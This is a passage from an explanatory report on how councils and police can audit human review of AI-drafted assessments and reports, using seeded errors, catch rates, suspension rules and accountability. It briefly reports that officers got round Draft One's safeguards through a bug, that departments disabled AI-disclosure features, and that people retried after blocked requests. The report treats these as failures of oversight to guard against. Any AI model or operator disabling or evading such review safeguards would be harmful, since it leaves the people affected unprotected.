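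Staff might not challenge a draft if they think they know which answer their employer wants. The EDPS describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness even when nobody had stated those interests. Social workers know that their council is short of money, so they may assume it prefers refusals. A manager who wants them to challenge draft refusals has to say so, and must not hold it against them when they do.

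Some faults are too widespread to fix one draft at a time. The EDPS recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which lets staff pause the whole system over a suspected fault without fear of reprisal. The ICO suggests having a manual or partly manual process to fall back on, and agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the problem.

If the tool saves two and a half hours per assessment, as in Swindon's pilot, suspending it for a month would add 250 hours of work on the 100 assessments alone. Whoever has to find those hours will be tempted to wait for more evidence. The council should therefore decide in advance what would trigger a suspension, such as two invented safeguarding concerns in a month. It could then suspend the tool only for the affected group, such as visits with an interpreter. Social workers also need to write some assessments unaided throughout the year, or the manual process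 may not work when the tool is suspended.

### The objection that people will just tick the boxes

Social workers already fill in a lot of forms, and some will object that these controls add more without making anyone more careful. The evidence partly supports them. Nurses often treat double checks on medicines as a formality, Ghosh and colleagues found no benefit from combining two prompts, and the psychiatric experiment found no effect from forcing steps. The experiments were also short. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment took 15 minutes on average and Ghosh and colleagues' took about an hour, so neither shows whether a prompt still has any effect by a social worker's two-hundredth assessment.

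This is a good argument against asking people to confirm that they were careful. It is much weaker against a lock, which works whether or not anyone is concentrating, or against a field that staff must check the recording to fill in correctly. Staff can still invent the answer, but that is a bigger step than ticking a box, and a colleague can find out.

The council can also avoid some of the extra work. The British Association of Social Workers already advises practitioners to keep their own notes, so the few lines they write before opening the draft can serve as those notes. If a required field hasn't led to a correction in six months, the council should test whether reviewers are filling it in properly, then improve or remove it. It should be slower to remove a field about abuse, because one correction in several years could justify keeping it.

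### The council's workflow

The imaginary council could handle its three kinds of document as follows. The review times are estimates to try out and adjust. Those for close review assume a forty-minute visit and a draft of about 1,500 words.

| Step | Meeting notes (light review) | Annual care reviews (standard review) | Eligibility and safeguarding assessments (close review) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the draft opens, on the same day | Someone who attended answers whether anyone raised a concern about a particular person: ½ minute | Social worker writes down the main facts and a view of what the person needs: 3 minutes | Social worker does the same and fills in the required fields: 5 minutes |
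| 2. Read the source record | Not needed | Not needed in full | Social worker reads the whole transcript: 25 minutes |
| 3. Check the draft | Same person checks the sense, names, dates and actions: 1 minute | Social worker adds missing facts and follows the links for about five key statements: 6 minutes | Social worker checks every statement and plays the audio for any that could change the decision: 12 minutes |
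| 4. Conclude and sign | Same person signs that version: ½ minute | Social worker compares the draft's conclusion with the earlier view, then signs: 1 minute | Social worker works out the person's needs from the checked facts, explains any difference from the draft, then signs: 8 minutes |
| 5. Decide | No decision to make | Manager reads the approved version and the social worker's note: 5 minutes | Manager does the same, and rings the person or family before refusing support: 10 minutes |
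| Total | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | 60 minutes |

Before the first step, the system searches the council's records for the warning signs described earlier, such as a recent fall, and moves any care review with one to close review. It also moves a care review if the social worker proposes a cut in support or the draft includes one, and a meeting note if the person who attended answers "yes" to the question about a concern. The 20 riskiest assessments also go to a second reader before the manager decides, which adds about five hours a month.

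In the month described earlier, these rules put 175 documents in close review, 230 care reviews in standard review and 595 notes in light review. The checking takes about 252 hours, excluding second readings. Giving every document 15 minutes would take about the same time, 250 hours, but each assessment would get a quarter of the time it gets under these rules, and each rota note more than seven times as much.

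The extra 1,000 minutes the council first considered would cover fewer than 17 close reviews, so most of the review time has to come from time the tool saves. If it saves as much as Swindon's did, it would free 250 hours a month across the 100 assessments, nearly enough to check all 1,000 documents. Some of that checking isn't new work, because managers had to read assessments before the tool arrived.

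The council will lose the time it needs for review if it treats every hour saved on writing as spare. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but creates fifteen minutes of checking for someone more experienced, and points out that the work has only moved. Swindon's staff took an hour and a half to write up an assessment with the tool, and close review adds 50 minutes for the social worker. Unless Swindon's figure already includes some of that checking, the council should allow about two hours and twenty minutes per assessment when it sets caseloads.

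## Testing whether review works and who answers when it fails

The imaginary council's workflow takes about 252 hours of staff time a month. The council can most easily collect signatures, edit counts and override rates, but none of these measures how many errors staff catch in that time.

### What signatures and edit counts can show

A signature shows who approved a document and when. The timestamp may reveal that someone approved a 1,500-word assessment in twenty seconds, but otherwise the signature doesn't show whether the reviewer was careful.

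An edit count shows only that somebody changed the text. Draft One, made by the US company Axon, drafts police reports from body-camera recordings. Departments can require officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words before submitting a report. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), moving words counts as a change. An officer could therefore meet the 10% threshold on a 400-word draft by moving a 40-word paragraph, without correcting any errors, while an officer with an accurate draft would have to make unnecessary changes.

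Edit counts also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to errors. Axon says in its *Detailed Description of Use Case* that officers routinely make the same stylistic and formatting edits, and that it is building a feature to learn these preferences from past reports. Once the tool writes dates the way a department prefers, officers will make fewer edits even if they catch just as many errors.

A long run of unedited drafts is worth looking into, but it doesn't prove carelessness. If 5% of drafts contain a consequential error, about one in five runs of 30 drafts will contain none. Someone should compare a few of the drafts with the recordings before drawing conclusions.

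An override rate is the share of drafts whose conclusion the reviewer rejects. Suppose two teams each reject four conclusions in 100 assessments, an override rate of 4%. The first team caught all four wrong conclusions in its drafts, while the second caught only four of twelve. A team that rejected four correct conclusions would also have a rate of 4%. A sudden change in the rate is more informative than its level, particularly after a software update, because it suggests that either the drafts or the reviewers have changed.

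### Comparing the draft, the final document and the source record

To measure the catch rate, an auditor needs the AI draft, the final document and the source record. The auditor first compares the draft with the source record to find the tool's errors, then checks whether each one is still in the final document. The auditor should also compare the final document with the source record, because reviewers make mistakes of their own. For Mr Hall, the results might look like this:

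| Source record | AI draft | Final document | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two falls this month | Left out | Two falls this month | Caught |
| Manages the stairs "on a good day" | Manages the stairs independently | Manages the stairs independently | Missed |
| Daughter phones every evening | Daughter visits daily | Daughter phones daily | Caught |
| Lives alone | Lives alone | Lives with his daughter | Reviewer's own error |

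The reviewer caught two of the tool's three errors and added a new one. If the council had only the final document, it would find two errors but couldn't tell which one came from the software.

Comparing the draft with the final document is much less work, and software can do it. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes a project in which a language model summarises officers' edits so that the company can learn how accurate Draft One is. The description mentions no check against the recording. Without one, an error that the officer missed looks the same as a correct sentence, because the officer changed neither, so the tool will seem more accurate when officers miss more errors.

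The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* reports that police in Boulder, Colorado, tried auditing AI-generated reports against video footage each month. Oklahoma City's police tried comparing AI-generated reports with reports that officers had written themselves. Boulder's method is better for finding omissions, because an officer may leave out the same fact as the software.

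Auditors miss errors too, which makes reviewers look better than they are. Suppose a batch of drafts contains ten errors and reviewers correct six. The auditor can see those six by comparing the drafts with the reviewed versions, but finds only three of the remaining four. The catch rate appears to be six out of nine, or 67%, when it is really 60%.

A bigger difficulty is that consequential errors are fairly rare. If 5% of the council's 100 monthly assessments contain one, an auditor would have to check eight months of assessments to collect 40 errors. The workflow allows 37 minutes for reading each transcript and checking the draft, so this would take almost 500 hours. The council can get a rough answer with much less work by planting errors itself.

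### Planted weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have done this for years. Very few bags contain a bomb or a gun, and people miss more targets when targets are rare, as Wolfe's experiment showed. With threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had inserted one. If it had, the screener checks the image again without the fake weapon; otherwise, staff search the bag.

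In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They also had the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the projected weapons also found more of the real items. A screener whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

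However, the scores overstated how well screeners detected real items. Screeners found 79% of the real items but a higher share of the projected ones. Earlier research at an international airport had found that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic, which may have made them easier to spot.

The study is good evidence that planted threats can measure screeners' performance, but it doesn't establish that they improve it. Airports hope that seeing more threats and getting immediate feedback will keep screeners alert. Scores at this airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had got better at finding weapons or just learned to recognise the images.

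For AI drafts, the lesson is to use realistic errors and replace them often. Draft One has an optional setting that instead adds absurd sentences to the report, including one about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", and officers can't submit the report until they delete these. This may make officers scroll through the report, but it doesn't test whether they can find a plausible mistake. It also can't produce a catch rate, because the software makes every officer remove every absurd sentence.

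In a Carnegie Mellon University exercise described by the Federation of American Scientists, experienced police officers corrected prewritten reports that contained invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of the errors, including a false statement that a suspect had been holding a knife. The officers had no training in editing AI text and knew it was a research exercise, so they may do better at work. The same project also found an AI error that would be a good model for a seeded one. The AI's source information included the fact that an assault victim had not gone to a medical facility, but not the reason. The AI wrote that the victim had refused to go.

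### What 26 out of 40 means

Suppose the council plants one error in each of five of its 100 assessments every month. After eight months, reviewers have found 26 of the 40 planted errors, for an estimated catch rate of 65%.

With only 40 errors, luck could have affected the result quite a lot. One standard formula for the 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

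Here p is the observed catch rate (0.65), n is the number of seeded errors (40) and z is 1.96, the value for a 95% interval. The answer is about 0.64 ± 0.14, so the true catch rate is probably between 50% and 78%. If the month's drafts also contain five real errors, catch rates in that range would leave between 1.1 and 2.5 after review, on average.

Narrowing the range to about five percentage points either way would take about 350 seeded errors, or almost six years at five a month. The tool would change several times before then, so the council will have to rely on a rough estimate, which is still far better than none.

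The overall figure can also hide a weakness in catching one type of error. Suppose 20 of the 40 errors were unsupported additions and 20 were omissions, and reviewers found 18 of the additions but only eight of the omissions. The catch rates are 90% and 40%. Even with so few errors of each type, the intervals (70% to 97% and 22% to 61%) don't overlap.

In the GP notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, 77% of the major errors were omissions. If the council's drafts have a similar mix, its reviewers are catching about 51% of errors, not 65%. The council should either seed errors in the proportions its audits find or weight the results to match.

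The council can't fairly rank individual social workers on these results. At the airport, each screener had to be tested with roughly 100 projected weapons to reach the minimum reliability for comparing groups, and with an average of 214 to reach the level that Buser and colleagues recommend when the result has consequences for the person. If 20 social workers share the council's assessments, each will get about three seeded errors a year and would need about 70 years to reach 214.

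### Keeping seeded errors out of real records

A false statement planted by the council could do as much harm as one invented by the AI. The software should therefore put the seeded error in a separate copy and leave the AI draft untouched. Draft One similarly keeps its absurd sentences out of the stored original by adding them only after the AI has finished writing.

When the reviewer signs the test copy, the software records whether the seeded error is still there, then shows it to the reviewer. The software then removes the false statement, or restores the missing one if the error was an omission, and keeps the reviewer's other corrections. The release lock described earlier keeps the document from the manager and out of the case file until the reviewer signs the corrected version.

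Someone outside the team should keep a register of every seeded error, with its exact wording and the document it is in, and check each evening that the software has removed all those due for removal. The evening check matters because software safeguards can fail. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, reports that a bug allowed officers to get round Draft One's safeguards at least three times. If a seeded error reaches a case file, the council should correct every copy, tell anyone who relied on it and stop seeding live drafts until it knows what went wrong.

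Some errors are too dangerous to plant in a live draft. A social worker who reads a planted claim that Mr Hall has talked about suicide may rightly ring his doctor before finishing the review. The council should test errors like this on copies of old cases, and should never plant errors in an urgent safeguarding assessment. Reviewers will probably catch fewer errors in old cases because they never met the people involved, so the council should report those results separately.

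Like the airport's screeners, staff should know that they are being tested with planted errors, but not which drafts contain them. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no projected threat. A reviewer who has just found the planted error may relax similarly, which is a good reason to reveal it only after sign-off.

### A rule for suspending the tool

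Under EU rules, screeners who score below a set threshold on detecting projected images of weapons must have extra training, and many must recertify before they screen again. The council has too few results to suspend individual social workers, but it can use a similar threshold to suspend the tool.

A test of review first needs a threshold for the share of AI errors that reviewers must catch. Suppose an audit finds two consequential errors in every 100 assessments written by staff, compared with five in every 100 AI drafts. Reviewers would have to catch 60% of the AI's errors just to match the staff-written assessments. The council might reasonably ask for 70%.

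Finding 26 of 40 seeded errors is below that target, but the interval extends to 78%, so reviewers could simply have been unlucky. If they found 22 or fewer, the whole interval would be below 70%. The council could write the rule like this:

- If reviewers find 22 or fewer of 40 seeded errors, staff stop using the tool for these assessments immediately.
- If they find between 23 and 31, a second reader checks every assessment until the next 40 results are in.
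- After a suspension, staff can use the tool again once they have found at least 32 of 40 errors in a test on old cases.

The council needn't wait for all 40 results, because the eighteenth miss triggers a suspension. Reaching eighteen misses could still take months, so the council also needs faster rules, such as suspending the tool after two invented safeguarding concerns in a month.

Suspending a tool because reviewers are missing its errors is reasonable even if the tool works as well as it did when managers bought it, though some of them will object. Keeping it in use would create the situation Ben Green warned about, in which a promise of review justifies a tool that would otherwise look too flawed to use.

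### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Police reports show how much depends on which records an organisation keeps. A report can influence whether prosecutors charge someone, and an officer may rely on it in court months or years later.

Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera but doesn't analyse the video. The officer chooses the recordings, gives the type of incident and can speak or type extra details. A language model then writes the report, leaving bracketed gaps where it needs more information. The officer edits the draft and types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it and are willing to testify to its accuracy. By default, the tool won't write reports on felonies or arrests, but a department can change this. The log records whether an officer changed the incident type and tried again after a request was blocked.

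Two features described in Axon's guide weaken the review. An officer can copy up to half of the draft, in small pieces, before having to sign the statement. When a department creates a new user role, people in that role can read transcripts and generate reports but can't play the recordings, so they can't check a doubtful sentence against the audio unless an administrator changes the default.

The best-known AI error in a police report is probably from Heber City, Utah, where the report described an officer turning into a frog. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) recounts that *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Nobody would sign that report by accident, but a crime drama on the same television could have added a threat or a gun, which would be much easier to miss.

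In July 2025, EFF published an investigation that called Draft One impossible to audit meaningfully. The tool didn't save its first draft, and the text disappeared when the officer closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, couldn't list which of their reports the tool had helped to write. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports, but only because it required each one to include a disclosure that staff could search for.

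Police departments can also turn off the features that mark which reports AI wrote. The journalist Tekendra Parmar uncovered documents showing that agencies have done this, which Marketplace covers in *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025).

California has since made some of these records compulsory through a law dated 10 October 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB524*, 2025). *Penal Code section 13663* requires any police report written wholly or partly with AI to disclose this and name the program. The officer must sign the report to verify that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and the footage it drew on.

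Utah requires less. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since May 2025, requires agencies to have a policy on generative AI and each report written with its help to carry a disclaimer. The author must also certify that they have checked the report for accuracy. AGORA's summary of the law, *Utah S.B. 180 (Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence)*, lists no duty to keep the draft. An auditor in Utah may therefore know that AI helped write a report and that an officer vouched for it, but be unable to find out what the officer corrected.

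Axon responded to the new laws with a feature for keeping original drafts, scheduled for December 2025. The feature addresses much of EFF's criticism, but it is off by default and doesn't save intermediate versions. California's law doesn't require those versions either, and an auditor can calculate a catch rate without them by using the first draft, the final report and the footage.

The record still has a gap, because Draft One stores only the fact that officers provided details before it wrote the draft, not the details they spoke or typed. Suppose the first draft states that a suspect smelled of alcohol, but nobody mentions this on the recording. The officer may have typed it or the model may have made it up, and an auditor can't tell which. A council should keep any notes its staff give to the tool, because those notes are part of the source record.

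The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept reports written with AI, according to EFF. The evidence that AI report-writing tools save time is mixed, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the most rigorous study so far found that they saved no time.

The latest complaints concern Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in details such as names and addresses. Police in Lafayette tested it for seven months, and one officer wrote that errors had increased the time a form took from 30 seconds to three minutes, according to Techdirt, which cites *Forbes*. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to the product. The officers' emails are useful evidence of the errors they noticed, but finding the ones they missed would take an audit.

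### Who answers for a missed error

Suppose Mr Hall breaks his hip falling on the stairs, which the signed assessment states he manages independently. Under the State of Oregon's document on human review, the reviewer should accept that an error like this is "on me". The EDPS checklist calls for organisations to look for the causes without making anyone a scapegoat.

When a system fails, the nearest human can take the blame, even if that person had little control over it. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash, while the person in a moral crumple zone protects the system and the organisations behind it by absorbing the blame.

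Garrett applies Elish's idea to British social workers who use Magic Notes and Microsoft's Copilot, and questions the AI industry's assurance that the "human in the loop" has the ethical capacity to override the AI. The idea fits because the social worker didn't choose the tool, set the caseload or decide when the supplier would delete the recording, but their name is on the assessment. Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the Ada Lovelace Institute's study, reports the study's finding that many social workers accept this.

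There is still a good case for personal accountability, because people probably read more carefully when they may have to defend every sentence in court. King County's prosecutors described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who was never at the scene. They warned that certifying a false report could be "devastating for the case, the community and the officer". A defence lawyer could bring up the mistake for years, every time the officer who certified the report testified.

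Without personal accountability, people can use the software as an excuse. EFF worries that an officer who lied in a report could blame the AI, and that nobody could disprove this without the first draft. Boulder police try to prevent this by making each report "100 percent the responsibility" of the officer who wrote it, their spokesperson told Westword.

So the reviewer and the software can each be blamed for the other's mistakes. Keeping the first draft helps show where an error came from. If "manages the stairs independently" was in the AI draft, the social worker missed the error but didn't introduce it. If it wasn't, the social worker can't blame the tool.

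Seeded errors can help establish whether the social worker should have caught the error, which the draft can't show. If the council's reviewers find only 40% of seeded omissions, most of them would probably have missed the omission of "on a good day" too. Disciplining one of them would be unfair and wouldn't help the next person in Mr Hall's position. The council knew how often its staff missed omissions and carried on using the tool, so it should answer for that decision.

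If the social worker instead had a protected hour for the review, but signed after twenty seconds and made up the answer in the field about falls, the council should treat that as a personal failure. It should still ask the manager why nobody noticed the twenty-second review, and ask the supplier whether other customers had reported similar omissions.

Oregon's "on me" is fair for what the reviewer controls, mainly doing the checks honestly and reporting problems they couldn't fix, but not for the caseload or the choice of tool. Punishing honest misses would also make staff stop reporting errors they discover after sign-off, and the council would lose some of its best information about what review fails to catch.

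### What affected people are told and what they can correct

People care whether someone checks the draft. Meers and colleagues recruited 1,127 carers in England for a survey experiment and analysed 1,102 responses. Each carer read about Alex, an invented person with mobility problems who gets upset during a care assessment. In one version, the social worker typed notes. In another, AI summarised the recording and the social worker checked the summary, correcting it where necessary. In the third, the social worker used the AI summary without checking it against the recording. The carers rated how fair the process was, and the table gives some of the average scores out of 5.

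| Statement about the process | Social worker's notes | AI summary, checked | AI summary, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provided enough information for a fair decision | 3.66 | 3.69 | 2.86 |
| Was transparent | 3.63 | 3.65 | 2.78 |
| Gave Alex enough control | 3.36 | 3.14 | 2.37 |
| Treated Alex as a person | 3.85 | 3.49 | 2.76 |
| Respected Alex's privacy | 3.96 | 3.38 | 3.01 |

The carers rated the checked summary about as highly as the social worker's notes on six of the survey's nine measures. The summary did worse on privacy and on treating Alex as a person, and more checking is unlikely to fix either problem.

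The sample wasn't representative of all carers, and reading about Alex is different from having your own mother assessed. For anyone planning a review arrangement, the bigger limitation is that the carers rated a description of checking, which a council can give families even if its staff catch few errors. A council should therefore promise checking only if it has measured what share of errors its staff catch, and it should publish the result.

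Before the visit, the council should tell Mr Hall that AI will write the first draft and that he can refuse to be recorded without losing any help. His copy of the assessment should repeat that AI drafted it, name the person who checked it and explain how he can correct it. Some of the carers in the survey wanted this, including one who thought the person should automatically get a copy of the summary and be able to correct it.

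When Mr Hall's daughter rings to say that the assessment leaves out his falls, the council should first correct the file and ask the manager to reconsider the decision. Someone should then check the original AI draft. If the draft also left out the falls, the omission counts as an error missed in review, and the council should include similar omissions in the next set of seeded errors. If the social worker deleted the falls while editing, the council should treat the omission as a training problem rather than a fault in the tool.

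The council can't treat a lack of corrections as proof that its assessments are accurate. Mr Hall may be too proud to point out that he can't manage the stairs, and some people have no relative to do it for them. Each month, the council could ring ten people chosen at random, with an interpreter where necessary, and check the main facts of their assessments with them. That would take a few hours and reach people who would never have complained.
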